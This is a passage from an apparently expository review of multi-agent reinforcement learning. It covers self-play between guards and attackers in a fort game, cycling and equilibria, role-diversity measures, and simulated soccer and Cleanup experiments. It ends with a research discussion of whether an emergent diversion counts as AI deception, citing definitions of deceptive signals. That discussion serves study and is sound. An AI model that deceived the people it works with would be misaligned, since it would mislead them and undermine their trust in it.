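The guards and the attackers both learn, so the value of a diversion changes during training. We have to follow both teams' training together to see why the diversion appeared and later failed.

### Learning from losses

Self-play means training an agent against opponents that are also learning, or against earlier versions of itself. In chess, one network can play both sides, but the two sides in the fort game have different jobs, so Deka and Sycara trained two networks against each other. They describe this approach as inspired by self-play.

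Suppose the attackers discover by chance an approach from the left that the guards usually miss. Their updates make this approach more common, so the guards lose more games and their average return falls. Sometimes, though, a guard happens to turn left in time. The guards' returns in those games are much higher than usual, so their updates make turning left more likely. The attackers' returns then fall, and their next updates favour whatever still gets through. Each team thus learns new strategies in response to the other's success, without a designer having to supply them.

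This works best when the teams are well matched. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues, 2019) explains why, using the Elo model that rates chess players. In this model, the chance $p$ of winning is an S-shaped function of the difference in skill, with a slope proportional to $p(1-p)$. That product is 0.25 when $p$ is 50% but only about 0.01 when $p$ is 99%, so a small improvement in skill changes the chance of winning about 25 times as much in an even contest as in one where $p$ is 99%, which gives training a much stronger signal.

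In *Co-Evolving Complexity*, Hill (2025) tested how much the training opponent affects the tactics that agents learn. Four defenders move along one edge of a board with ten lanes, and one attacker sends units down the lanes. The defenders share a policy but have different special abilities. After 500 episodes of training against each other, the attacker threatened both sides of the board at once in 94% of episodes, and the defenders spread out to cover several lanes in 93%. An attacker that trained against randomly acting defenders used this flanking attack in only 14% of episodes, barely more than the 10% for an attacker acting at random. Defenders that trained against a random attacker spread out in 13%.

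Hill concludes that these tactics arise because the two sides adapt to each other. The results support a slightly weaker claim, that the tactics require a competent opponent, because Hill did not train either side against a skilled opponent that had stopped learning. Episodes against random defenders also lasted only 14 steps on average, compared with 83 in the main experiment, so the attacker had less time to use any tactic.

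### Hide-and-seek and capture the flag

Two larger experiments had already shown that competition between learning teams can produce a series of strategies. In the hide-and-seek game of Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, one to three hiders play against one to three seekers among walls, movable boxes and ramps. The hiders each get 1 point per time step if all of them are out of sight and lose 1 if a seeker sees any of them. The seekers get the opposite. They can't move for the first 40% of the episode, which gives the hiders time to prepare. No reward mentions boxes or ramps, but the agents learned to use both:

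| Stage | New strategy | Approximate episodes before it appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | Early in training |
| 2 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place | 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers use ramps to climb into the shelters | 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders move the ramps far away and lock them | 110 million |
| 5 | Seekers climb onto a box from a locked ramp and ride it to the shelter | 380 million |
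| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building a shelter | Not reported |

The agents divided work while sharing one policy, though none of these strategies is a diversion. Hiders often each brought a separate box to the building site. When defending against box riding, teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. These figures are only weak evidence of distinct roles because the hiders were doing the same job in different places.

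A variant in which the hiders had to protect food gave a clearer example. Two of the three hiders pushed the immobile seekers into a corner. The third followed at a distance, then quickly fetched a box to help trap the seekers there, without blocking its teammates' way out. Baker and colleagues had expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food instead.

Competition alone did not guarantee all six stages. Only two appeared when Baker and colleagues removed the walls and fixed the number of players and boxes, the box shapes and the starting positions. They also gave the critic, the network that estimates returns during training, information about the whole game, including what the agents could not see. Without this information, training with the same computing budget never got beyond using ramps.

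In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play capture the flag, in which each team tries to take the other's flag and bring it home. Because plain self-play can be unstable, they trained 30 agents together over about 450,000 games, drawing teammates and opponents of similar skill from this population. They also replaced weaker agents with altered copies of stronger ones. The resulting agents won more often than strong human players. Two professional game testers practised against one fixed pair for twelve hours and still won only 25% of games.

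The agents' habits changed during training. Waiting in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear became common early on. Following a teammate became very common midway and then mostly disappeared, while defending the home base increased towards the end. These are recognisable roles, but the published frequencies do not measure how often one teammate defended while another attacked. The agents also had separate networks, so even such a division would not show that copies of one network can take different roles.

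The fort experiment used far less computation than hide-and-seek. Hide-and-seek took 34 hours and 132 million episodes on a large distributed system to reach its fourth stage in the standard setup, while the fort run took one to two days on a single laptop. The fort game's shaping rewards probably account for much of the difference, since attackers earn a reward for every step towards the fort, whereas hiders get nothing for picking up a box until a shelter happens to keep them out of sight. The fort game also has no objects to manipulate, and every player sees all the others.

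### A small game in which neither side can settle

The average rewards in the fort game rise and fall in turn, and a simplified game with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The attackers either mass on one side or split up, leaving one attacker on the other side. The guards either follow the crowd or spread out. Both teams choose at the same time, and the attackers win with these probabilities:

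| | Guards follow | Guards spread |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers mass** | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| **Attackers split** | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Guards who follow the crowd can usually stop a massed attack, but they leave the other side open to a lone attacker. If they spread out, they can cover the lone attacker, but fewer of them are left to block a massed attack.

Suppose the teams take turns switching to the best reply. The attackers begin by massing, and the guards follow, which holds the attackers' chance of winning to 0.1. The attackers split and raise their chance to 0.8. The guards spread out and cut it to 0.3. The attackers mass again and raise it to 0.5, but the guards go back to following and return it to 0.1. Every switch helped the team that made it, yet both teams are back where they started. A graph of the attackers' chance would keep swinging between 0.1 and 0.8, with the guards' chance as its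 mirror image.

To avoid being predictable, each team has to mix its choices. Let $s$ be the probability that the attackers split and $f$ the probability that the guards follow. The attackers are safe from any change by the guards if they win equally often against both choices:

$$0.1(1-s)+0.8s = 0.5(1-s)+0.3s \quad\Rightarrow\quad s=\tfrac49$$

The guards are safe if massing and splitting work equally well against them:

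$$0.1f+0.5(1-f) = 0.8f+0.3(1-f) \quad\Rightarrow\quad f=\tfrac29$$

This is the game's Nash equilibrium. The attackers split 4/9 of the time, the guards follow 2/9 of the time, and the attackers win 37/90 of games, or about 41%. For any other mixture, the attackers' chance of winning is

$$W(s,f)=\tfrac{37}{90}+\tfrac{9}{10}\left(s-\tfrac49\right)\left(f-\tfrac29\right)$$

If the guards follow more than 2/9 of the time, the attackers gain by splitting more often. If the attackers split more than 4/9 of the time, the guards gain by following less often. So when each team makes small improvements against the other's current habits, the two probabilities circle the equilibrium without settling. When both teams take larger steps at the same time, the circles grow.

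At the equilibrium, a diversion and a massed attack each win 41% of the time. The attackers do better with both options than with either alone. They would win 10% of games if they could only mass, because the guards would always follow, and 30% if they could only split, because the guards would always spread out. A diversion can remain worth using even after the guards learn to counter it, because guards who prepared only for a massed attack would become vulnerable to a diversion again.

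The fort game is more complicated than this model. In the model's terms, the guards that lost to the diversion had already spread their positions, but their aim still followed the attackers. Guards can also watch an attack develop instead of choosing blindly at the start, so the model is useful only to the extent that they have to turn or move before they can tell which attack is coming.

### Progress and cycling

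Reward would swing whether each team kept finding stronger strategies or both kept returning to a few old ones, so the swings do not show whether the teams are improving. Baker and colleagues warn that reward is a poor measure of progress when the opponents are learning too. In hide-and-seek, the hiders' reward kept falling even after they had learned to lock all the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock them all.

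*A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard distinction between transitive and non-transitive games. In a transitive game, if strategy A beats B and B beats C, then A also beats C, so one can rank the strategies from best to worst. Rock-paper-scissors is non-transitive because each choice beats one alternative and loses to the other. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that a wide class of two-player games can be broken down into a transitive part and a cyclic part. In a purely transitive game, an agent that learns to beat its latest opponent also gets better against all the earlier ones, but when the cyclic part is large, it may lose the ability to beat them.

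Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that most games people enjoy combine both parts. In these games, very weak strategies lose to nearly everything and very strong ones beat nearly everything, while strategies of middling skill form many cycles. A diagram with skill as height and the amount of cycling as width would therefore look like a spinning top. They found this shape in nine games, and proved that Go contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies, mostly very weak ones. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) suggests that such cycles may be one reason human players get stuck at ratings between 1300 and 1700.

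If the fort game has this structure, moderately skilled teams might alternate between diversions and massed attacks. Both might matter less against very good guards, who might aim and turn quickly enough to stop either one. That would be progress for the guards because it would lower the numbers throughout the small game's table, whereas switching between following and spreading only moves them to a different entry in the same table.

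Researchers could check which happened by playing the attackers from each of the five released checkpoints against the guards from each checkpoint, 25 pairings in all. If the last guards stopped the diversion and did at least as well as earlier guards against every older attack, they would have made real progress. If they stopped the diversion but lost to an attack that earlier guards could stop, they would have been cycling at least in part. Deka and Sycara do not report these matches. Dodampegama and Sridharan later reported win rates, but only for guards and attackers from the same checkpoint, so we can't use them to tell which happened.

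### Training against past opponents

A common remedy for cycling is to keep training against old opponents. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how an agent trained without them, in plain self-play, can adapt too closely to one opponent and forget how to beat that opponent's past versions.

In fictitious self-play, the agent trains against an even mixture of all previous opponents. This stops it from forgetting how to beat earlier ones, but *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out that the agent may waste many games on opponents that are far too weak. Prioritised fictitious self-play chooses harder opponents more often. Suppose the guards beat three saved attacking teams in 90%, 60% and 30% of games, and the program selects each team in proportion to the guards' chance of losing to it.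 The guards then play 8% of their games against the weakest team, 33% against the middle one and 58% against the strongest.

*A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) treats these ways of training as versions of one method. Each side keeps a growing set of policies and repeatedly trains a new one against a weighted mixture of the other side's set. Putting all the weight on the newest policy is ordinary training against the current opponent, and weighting all policies equally is fictitious play. A third version, double oracle, computes the equilibrium among the policies found so far and uses its probabilities as the weights.

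Double oracle solves the small fort game quickly. Suppose the attackers start with only massing and the guards with only following. The attackers' best reply to following is to split, so they add splitting to their set. Their best mixture of the two policies against following guards is to split every time. The guards' best reply to that is to spread, so they add spreading to theirs. Each set now contains all of that side's choices, so the equilibrium is the one calculated above.

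Balduzzi and colleagues tested methods of this kind on Colonel Blotto, a game of dividing troops between battlefields, and on a continuous version of it. Training against a population gave much better results than plain self-play. These games are highly cyclic, since an opponent can beat almost any fixed division of troops by leaving some battlefields nearly empty and concentrating on the others. They resemble the choice between massing and splitting, so the result is probably relevant to the fort.

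A much larger comparison makes it less clear that a population is necessary. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 7,000 training runs on five two-player games with hidden information, such as a form of noughts and crosses in which players can't see each other's moves. It compares the trained policies by their exploitability, which is how well the strongest possible opponent could do against them. Methods based on fictitious play and double oracle did no better than well-tuned PPO and similar methods.

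Rudolph and colleagues think that earlier tests underrated PPO partly because researchers used too small an entropy bonus, the reward for keeping choices varied. In the small fort game, the bonus pulls the attackers' probability of splitting and the guards' probability of following towards one half, so the two probabilities spiral inwards and settle instead of circling endlessly. With an entropy coefficient of 0.1, the attackers would settle at splitting about 57% of the time and the guards at following about 25%, somewhat different from the equilibrium values of 44% and 22%.

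Neither approach is known to work better in games like the fort game. Balduzzi and colleagues used two-player games in which both players have the same options, and the games in the larger comparison have no teams. Each attacker in the fort game chooses its own actions, so the attackers must also coordinate any switch from one kind of attack to another.

### Training one guard policy against saved attackers

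Deka and Sycara trained a guard policy separately against a random mixture of the attackers' strategies, a simple form of training against past opponents that they call ensemble training. For each episode, the program chose one saved attacking policy, which did not learn. The training command in their repository starts from the guards at checkpoint 2520 and lists attackers from all five released checkpoints.

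The steady rise in the guards' average reward is good evidence that they improved against the saved attackers, but any successful learner would show a similar curve against opponents that can't adapt. Deka and Sycara do not break the curve down by attacker, so the guards may have improved mainly against the easier ones. If the program chose all five attacker checkpoints equally often, the guards faced the diversion in only a fifth of their episodes. Deka and Sycara also did not test the trained guards against new attackers.

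A policy that does well against a fixed set of opponents can still do badly against new ones, as in the small game. Suppose half the saved attackers mass and half split. Guards who always follow lose 45% of games to this set, and guards who always spread lose 40%, so training will favour spreading. New attackers trained against these guards would learn to mass every time and win 50% of games. The guards' reward would rise steadily during training, but they would end up worse off than at the equilibrium, where no attacker can win more than 41%.

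Retraining the attackers against the improved guards, with the guards held fixed, would show how much of this weakness the real guards have. If the new attackers rarely won, the guards would have learned something more general than replies to old attacks. If a diversion reappeared and worked, its form would show what ensemble training had missed.

### Testing guards with unfamiliar teammates

Rahman and colleagues trained a guard to work with unfamiliar teammates, a problem called ad hoc teamwork. This guard, the learner, also faced the released attackers of the "sneak" and "deceive" types. Each side had at most three agents during training and at most five during testing.

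Rahman and colleagues' method, Graph-based Policy Learning (GPL), has three parts. A network with memory summarises how each agent has been behaving, a second network predicts what each agent will do next, and a third estimates how single actions and pairs of actions contribute to the learner's return. GPL then weights these contributions by how likely the predicted actions are. Rahman and colleagues compared GPL with several methods, including a graph network without this calculation, learners without a graph network, and two methods that train a whole team together. For those two, they then placed one member of the trained team among agents it had not trained with.

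The learner gained 3 points for shooting an attacker and lost 3 if an attacker shot it. It gained 10 if the guards held out for 200 steps, lost 10 if an attacker reached the fort, and paid 0.1 for every shot. In games with up to five agents a side, the average returns over eight training runs were as follows, with 95% confidence bounds:

| Learner | Average return |
|---|---|
| GPL, choosing actions by probability | 16.82 ± 1.92 |
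| GPL, choosing the best-rated action | 14.20 ± 2.42 |
| Graph network with predicted actions as extra input | 8.12 ± 0.74 |
| Plain graph network | 7.01 ± 1.63 |
| Q-learning without a graph network | −3.51 ± 0.60 |
| Q-learning with predicted actions as extra input | −3.51 ± 1.51 |
| MADDPG, trained as a team | −4.83 ± 1.24 |
| DGN, trained as a team | −5.98 ± 0.82 |

GPL did much better than the alternatives, even in larger teams than it had trained with. Adding predictions of other agents' actions to another learner's input made little difference, so the way GPL used such predictions seems to have mattered. The size of its lead is less certain, because Rahman and colleagues searched for settings that worked for GPL in this game and then used the same settings for the other methods.

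These returns do not show how well GPL handled diversions, because Rahman and colleagues combined the results for both types of attacker. GPL may have gained more against one type than the other. It also faced the same two types of attacker in training and testing, where only the team sizes were new.

The changed rules make the diversion hard to isolate. An agent that was shot could return after a delay of up to 80 steps, so drawing fire hurt the attacking team less than in the original game. Rahman and colleagues also randomly chose each attacker's type separately whenever it entered, so one team could contain both types. Attackers using the "deceive" policy might not have had the teammates they needed for a coordinated diversion.

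A high return does not guarantee that the guards kept the fort. Because attackers could come back after being shot, a learner that shot nine of them and then lost the fort would still earn 17 points before deductions for its shots, slightly more than GPL's best average. Rahman and colleagues attribute much of GPL's success to shooting. Across training checkpoints, its return had a correlation of 0.85 with the value it assigned to a guard shooting an attacker within range. GPL may therefore have become a much better shot without getting any better at noticing an attacker waiting on the other side. To separate these skills, researchers would need to use only "deceive" attackers in some games and only "sneak" attackers in others, and count how often the fort fell in each.

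## Measuring whether a team has divided into roles

Deka and Sycara recognised the attackers' roles by watching games. With a numerical measure, they could have compared checkpoints over hundreds of games and tested whether the division into roles was more than an observer's impression. Several recent studies use System Neural Diversity (SND), but SND is zero for these attackers at every stage of training, however they play.

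### Comparing agents on the same observation

Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, measure how differently teammates would act if they all saw the same thing. Their program records what the agents observe in a number of games. It then feeds every recorded observation to every agent's policy and compares the resulting action distributions, pair by pair. For $n$ agents and a set $O$ of observations, SND is the average of these distances:

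$$\mathrm{SND}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)\,|O|}\sum_{i<j}\ \sum_{o\in O} W_2\big(\pi_i(o),\pi_j(o)\big)$$

Here $|O|$ is the number of observations, and $W_2$ is the Wasserstein distance, which is the least cost of shifting the probability in one distribution until it matches the other. The actions in these experiments are continuous quantities such as forces, and each policy outputs a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the action is a single number, the distance is:

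$$W_2=\sqrt{(\mu_i-\mu_j)^2+(\sigma_i-\sigma_j)^2}$$

Suppose two agents choose a sideways force, with positive numbers meaning right. For the first observation, agent 1 has a mean of 0.8 and agent 2 a mean of −0.4, both with a standard deviation of 0.3, so the distance is 1.2. For the second, both have a mean of 0.5, but their standard deviations are 0.1 and 0.5, so the distance is 0.4. The average over the two observations is 0.8, which is also the team's SND because there is only one pair of agents.

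In larger teams, SND depends on how many pairs differ. If four of five agents behave alike and the fifth is at distance $x$ from each of them, four of the ten pairs differ and SND is $0.4x$. If the team instead splits into groups of three and two at distance $x$ from each other, six pairs differ and SND is $0.6x$. A lone specialist therefore raises SND less than a more even split does, even if the specialist determines who wins.

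Bettini and colleagues intended SND to fall when more agents do the same job. They trained teams in which half the agents had to reach one goal and half another. As the team grew from two agents to eight, SND fell from 1.49 to 0.81, while Hierarchic Social Entropy, an older measure from robotics, rose from 1.49 to 1.91. When every agent had its own goal, SND stayed between about 1.4 and 1.5 over the same team sizes, while the older measure rose from 1.51 to 5.21. The older measure is therefore better for counting how many kinds of behaviour a team has, and SND is better for measuring how differently two typical teammates behave.

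SND also depends on the range and number of actions, so no fixed value shows that a team has divided into roles.

### Why SND is zero in the fort

Agents that share one policy without labels have the same action distribution for every observation, so every distance in the formula is zero, and so is the team's SND. The fort's discrete actions would require a different distance from the one used for bell curves, but it would also be zero between identical distributions.

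A shared policy might push right on observation A and left on observation B. If one agent sees A throughout a game and its teammate sees B, they move in opposite directions. SND misses this difference because it compares the two agents on the same observation, where both would push the same way.

In an experiment by Bettini and colleagues, two identical robots joined by a rod with an off-centre weight had to pass through a gap. A team with one shared network and a team with separate networks both earned the maximum reward, but only the second had a positive SND. The shared network inferred from the robots' movements which one was carrying more of the load and responded accordingly.

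The difference in SND still mattered in practice. When Bettini and colleagues added random errors to the trained robots' observations, the team with separate networks kept more of its reward. Roles that depend on observations can fail when those observations are wrong. The fort attackers may have the same weakness, since each has to see where it stands relative to the others. Deka and Sycara did not test them with such errors.

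When identical agents have labels, SND depends on whether the label counts as part of the observation. If it does, SND is still zero, because two copies given the same label act alike. If the copies exchange the rest of their observations but keep their own labels, SND can be positive. A study of labelled agents therefore has to state which version it used.

### Following each agent through its own game

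To detect the split in the fort, a measure has to compare what the attackers do in the situations they actually meet. Hu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Diagnosis via Measuring Role Diversity in Cooperative Multi-agent RL*, propose three measures of this kind:

- The action-based measure averages each agent's action probabilities over a stretch of play and compares the averages.
- The trajectory-based measure compares where agents go, using the overlap between the areas they can see.
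- The contribution-based measure compares the returns that the learning program expects from each agent.

The averaging in the action-based measure keeps momentary differences from being mistaken for roles. Two footballers passing a ball back and forth act differently at any one moment but similarly over a minute. Their paths may still differ, so Hu and colleagues add the trajectory-based measure.

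Suppose that in a simplified fort game, an attacker on the left has an average probability of 80% of waiting and 20% of advancing, while an attacker on the right has the reverse. Hu and colleagues compare such averages using the symmetric Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and about 1.66 here. The two attackers can still run the same network and have an SND of zero.

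The trajectory-based measure would fail in the fort because every player there sees the whole field, so the areas they see always overlap completely. Researchers would have to compare the players' positions directly.

Differences in position can also mislead, because attackers start in random places and take different paths even when they all do the same job. In the sneak stage, one attacker may go left round the guards and another right, although both are heading for the fort. A more useful measure would be how far the rearmost attacker trails the average of its teammates. To allow for ordinary stragglers, researchers could calculate the same gap for artificial teams made up of attackers from separate games. If the gap were much larger in real teams than in artificial ones at checkpoint 1600, but not at checkpoint 650, that would be good evidence of a learned division between advancing and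 waiting. Separate tests would be needed to show whether the advance also diverts the guards.

The result also depends on when in the game the measurement is taken. In a four-against-three StarCraft battle, Hu and colleagues found large action-based differences while the agents looked for good positions, smaller ones while they fired at the same enemy, and larger ones again after the enemy broke up their formation. An average over the whole game would hide much of this pattern. It could also understate the role difference during a diversion, which ends once the waiting attacker runs for the fort.

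### Soccer with a chosen amount of diversity

SND is more useful when teammates can have different policies. Bettini, Kortvelesy and Prorok (2024), in *The impact of behavioral diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, used it to control how much simulated soccer players differed. Their method, Diversity Control (DiCo), builds each player's policy from a part that all players share, $\pi_h$, and an individual deviation, $\pi_{h,i}$:

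$$\pi_i(o)=\pi_h(o)+\frac{\mathrm{SND}_{\text{des}}}{\widehat{\mathrm{SND}}}\,\pi_{h,i}(o)$$

$\widehat{\mathrm{SND}}$ is the current diversity of the deviations, and $\mathrm{SND}_{\text{des}}$ is the target the researchers set. If the deviations have a diversity of 0.4 and the target is 0.2, the program halves them. If the target is zero, the deviations vanish and all the players run one policy. Training still determines what the players do differently, so roles can emerge even though the researchers impose the amount of difference.

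The players had identical bodies, saw the whole pitch and shared one reward. The team earned 100 for scoring, lost 100 for conceding, and received smaller rewards for moving the ball towards the opponents' goal. In one version of the game the players could only push the ball, and in another they could also kick it. The opponents followed a hand-written program, which Bettini and colleagues chose so that every team would face the same opposition. Training began without opponents, and the researchers then added them and gradually raised their speed, precision and quality of decisions. They trained each type of team from three random seeds.

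In two-against-two games, teammates that shared one policy usually both chased the ball. Teams with unrestricted separate policies did better, but their players diverged so far that they gained little from shared skills such as dribbling. Teams with a controlled, intermediate level of diversity did best. The best diversity target was 0.75 for players that could kick the ball and 0.2 for those that could only push it, for whom 0.1 and 0.5 gave worse results. These teams learned to pass, with one player running towards the goal while the other brought the ball up the side. In another game, one player blocked an opponent while its teammate took the ball.

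The advantage also appeared in five-against-five games. In the version without kicking, teams with controlled diversity averaged about 1, compared with 0.75 for teams with a shared policy. A score of 1 means the learning team scored in every match, and −1 means the opponents did. In the version with kicking, controlled diversity again did best, while unrestricted teams failed to learn the task.

In both versions, one player became a goalkeeper, staying near its own goal and intercepting attacks, though no reward or label specified this job. To calculate SND, the researchers fed the other players' observations to the goalkeeper's policy, and it still tended to move towards its own goal. The role therefore came from that player's policy, which watching the game alone would not show. The waiting attacker in the fort, by contrast, has its role because of where it stands.

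Bettini and colleagues then played their best mixed team against their best shared-policy team in 10,000 five-against-five matches. Both had scored almost every time against the scripted opponents. The mixed team won 50.6% of the matches, had the ball more often and spent more time in its opponent's half. The winning percentage is hard to interpret because a match ends in a draw if nobody scores within 500 steps. If there were no draws, 50.6% would be only slightly more than one standard error above an even result. If a fifth of the matches were draws, the mixed team would have lost only 29.4%, which would be a large advantage. In either case, the test compares only one trained team of each kind, so playing more matches makes the comparison more precise but does not show how often a newly trained mixed team would be better.

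Finding the best target takes a separate training run for each value. Patel and Jerath (2026), in *Optimizing Team Behavior via Extremum-seeking Control in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the target during training instead. Their program repeatedly moves it slightly up and down, measures whether the team's return rises or falls with it, and shifts it in the direction that raises the return. With three agents, the target settled near zero when all had to reach one goal, at about 0.8 for two goals and at 1.2 to 1.3 for three. Patel and Jerath warn that returns also change when opponents adapt. In the fort, such a program could raise or lower the attackers' diversity target because of a change in returns that came from the guards improving.

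### Counting how many players crowd the ball

When teammates are copies of one another, their division into roles has to be measured from what they do on the field. In *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football* (Liu, Lever and colleagues, 2021), two-player teams control simulated human bodies with 56 movable joints, and both teammates run copies of one policy. The paper measures division of labour as the share of time steps in which exactly one player of a team is within two metres of the ball. This share is near 1 if one player usually goes for the ball while the other stays away, and low if both crowd the ball.

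The statistic fell during roughly the first day of training, or 1.5 billion time steps, as the players learned to run and chase the ball together. It then rose above 0.85 by the end of training, after 80 billion steps, when a player would often run upfield in anticipation of a pass while its teammate went for the ball. The shaping rewards for moving towards the ball and moving the ball towards the goal did not directly encourage these runs. Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with three separately trained populations of 16 players, and collected the statistics in matches against opponents not used in training.

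SND would have been zero before and after this change. The simple count detects it, but only because the researchers already knew to look for crowding around the ball. The count also doesn't record which player is near the ball, so two players who swapped places every second could score as highly as two with lasting roles.

Liu and colleagues also measured what each player's decisions depended on. They moved one object or player to a random place and calculated how much the policy's action probabilities changed. After about five hours of training, moving the ball had 40 times as much effect as moving the teammate. By the end of training, it had less than five times as much effect. The players had therefore become much more responsive to each other. Copies of one policy need this responsiveness to divide the work by position.

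### Replacing teammates with copies

A difference between teammates may contribute nothing to the team. *Emergent Heterogeneous Strategies from Homogeneous Capabilities in Multi-Agent Systems* (Fernandez, Zaroukian and colleagues, 2021) tested this by removing the difference. Three predators with identical bodies chased one prey, which was smaller, accelerated 33% faster and had a 30% higher top speed. The predators had separate networks but shared a reward whenever one of them touched the prey.

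After training, the researchers replaced the three predators' policies with three copies of one predator's policy, testing each predator's policy in turn. They did this for two separately trained groups and ran 1,000 test episodes for each team. In both groups, the original trio hit the prey more often than any team of copies.

Fernandez and colleagues infer that each predator had learned a different strategy that benefited the team. Teams made of three copies of one predator also scored differently from one another, but that could partly reflect differences in skill. The original trio beat even three copies of its best member, which is stronger evidence. Unfamiliar teammates might still explain this result, because each policy had learned alongside the other two and never with copies of itself. A fairer test would also train a team with identical policies from the start.

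The same study shows that mixing strategies is not helpful in itself. The researchers wrote two fixed strategies, a chaser that heads for the prey's current position and an interceptor that heads for where the prey is going. Against the trained prey, teams of three averaged these numbers of hits:

| Team | Prey from first group | Prey from second group |
|---|---|---|
| Three interceptors | 1.55 | 1.44 |
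| Two interceptors, one chaser | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| One interceptor, two chasers | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| Three chasers | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The mixed teams had more behavioural diversity than the three interceptors but did worse, because the interceptors were simply better hunters.

The replacement test can't be applied to the fort, where the attackers are already copies.

### Cleaners and eaters

*Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (Mao and Perrault, 2026) compared shared and separate weights in teams of small language models. In its version of the game Cleanup, seven agents live beside a river and an orchard, and the team's return is the number of apples eaten. Apples grow only while the river is clean enough, but cleaning it brings no direct reward. At each decision, an agent chooses from a short list of actions, such as eating an apple or cleaning a patch of dirt.

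Every agent used the same language model, and training changed only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. The team ate an average of 93.25 apples over 20 test episodes when each agent had its own adapter, and 0.10 when all seven shared one.

With separate adapters, the agents became three eaters, three cleaners that ate nothing, and one agent that hardly moved. No prompt or reward assigned these roles. Agents with the shared adapter all behaved similarly. During training, the shared adapter occasionally reached about 55 apples but then lost the ability. Mao and Perrault attribute the loss to conflicts between updates for cleaning and updates for eating.

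This comparison between shared and separate adapters used one training seed, and Mao and Perrault checked the division of roles on only one seed. The individual apple counts also don't match the team's reported average. Each eater collected about 57 to 60 apples, or roughly 175 together, which is nearly twice that average, so the counts must come from different episodes or a different run.

Separate weights alone did not divide the team into stable roles. When agents with separate adapters had to write out their actions instead of choosing from the menu, all seven ate apples, and the one that ate the most changed from episode to episode. The team averaged about 60 apples, with a standard deviation of 48.

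Another of their games shows that very different behaviour need not mean useful roles. In a kitchen where each of two cooks could make soup alone, one loaded onions in 69% of its choices, while the other waited in 72%. Any measure based on actions would show a strong split. Mao and Perrault describe the pair as one worker and one idler, and found that both could deliver soups when left alone. But the worker delivered only four alone, while the pair averaged 6.8, so the idler may have contributed more than its waiting suggests. In a kitchen where neither cook could reach everything, the two roles clearly depended on each other, since each cook delivered nothing alone and the pair averaged 7.57 soups.

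### What a network can do and what training finds

The soccer players with shared weights crowded the ball, while the fort attackers with shared weights split up. A shared policy could still produce a goalkeeper, because players in different places have different contexts, and the policy could make whichever player is furthest back guard the goal. Bettini and colleagues write that a goalkeeper is impossible in a shared-policy team because all its players must act alike in the same context, but the same study describes its shared-policy teams as crowding together "despite being able to learn different behaviors based on the context".

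In another of its experiments, the researchers gave the five players different sizes and speeds and trained them from a fixed formation. The shared policy learned to infer each player's role from its starting position. When the players instead started in a line in random order, they all used the same strategy.

A shared network sometimes lacks the information to assign roles. Bettini and colleagues placed four agents at a crossroads with food at the end of each corridor. The agents could see only the squares around them and did not know their own positions, so they all received the same empty view. With shared weights and no labels, they could not reliably choose different corridors. Adding labels removed this obstacle and improved the results, but the team still learned more slowly and scored lower than agents with controlled diversity. Similarly, in Cleanup each prompt gave the agent's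 number, but the shared adapter still failed to learn stable roles.

Even agents with separate networks may not learn a useful division of roles. In a game of tag with two chasers and one evader, chasers with unrestricted separate policies both took the shortest path to the evader, much as chasers with a shared policy did. Raising the SND target from 0.3 to 0.6 almost doubled the reward over five training seeds. The chasers learned to approach from two sides and cut off escape routes. Unrestricted policies also allowed these tactics, but training had settled on a simpler strategy.

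Differences in rewards and opponents may explain why the fort attackers divided into roles while the soccer players did not. The soccer team earned an immediate reward for moving the ball forward, which a crowd of players can do. The soccer team's scripted opponents became stronger during training but never learned new ways to exploit crowding. The fort's guards learned to stop attackers that advanced together, which made holding back more valuable. Random starting positions are a less likely explanation, because players in the two-against-two soccer games also started in random places.

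The humanoid footballers fit this explanation, since they shared weights, faced learning opponents and eventually stopped crowding the ball. But they also had memory, had practised separate football drills, and trained for 80 billion steps, compared with 150 million for the five-against-five soccer teams. Researchers could separate these causes by training the shared-policy soccer teams for much longer, half of them against the scripted opponents and half against opponents that keep learning. If only the teams facing learning opponents stopped crowding the ball, learning opponents would be the likely cause. If both groups stopped, the original teams may have needed more training.

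## Whether an emergent diversion is deception

A team can divide into roles without fooling anyone, as in soccer, where opponents can see which player has stayed back to guard the goal. Deka and Sycara make a stronger claim about the attackers of the fort, writing that they "had successfully deceived" a guard. Whether that claim is right depends on what deception means, and researchers who build deceptive programs often do not define it. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule report in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) that 39% of the 18 papers in a review of deceptive algorithms in games gave no formal definition.

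### Benefit, false belief and intention

The loosest definitions come from the study of animal signals. A plover that drags its wing as if it were broken draws a fox away from its nest, and biologists can call this deceptive without deciding what the plover has in mind. Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, apply the same idea to AI. A sender produces a signal, which may be words or an action, and a receiver forms a belief and acts on it. The signal is deceptive if:

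- the receiver's action benefits the sender, or could do so
- the action is reasonable given what the receiver believes
- the receiver's belief differs from the sender's

Chen and colleagues want to avoid assumptions about intention, although the last condition still requires the sender to have something like a belief. They distinguish deception from lucky errors by looking for signals that become more likely as the reward for sending them increases, recur in similar situations, and change the receiver's behaviour in controlled tests.

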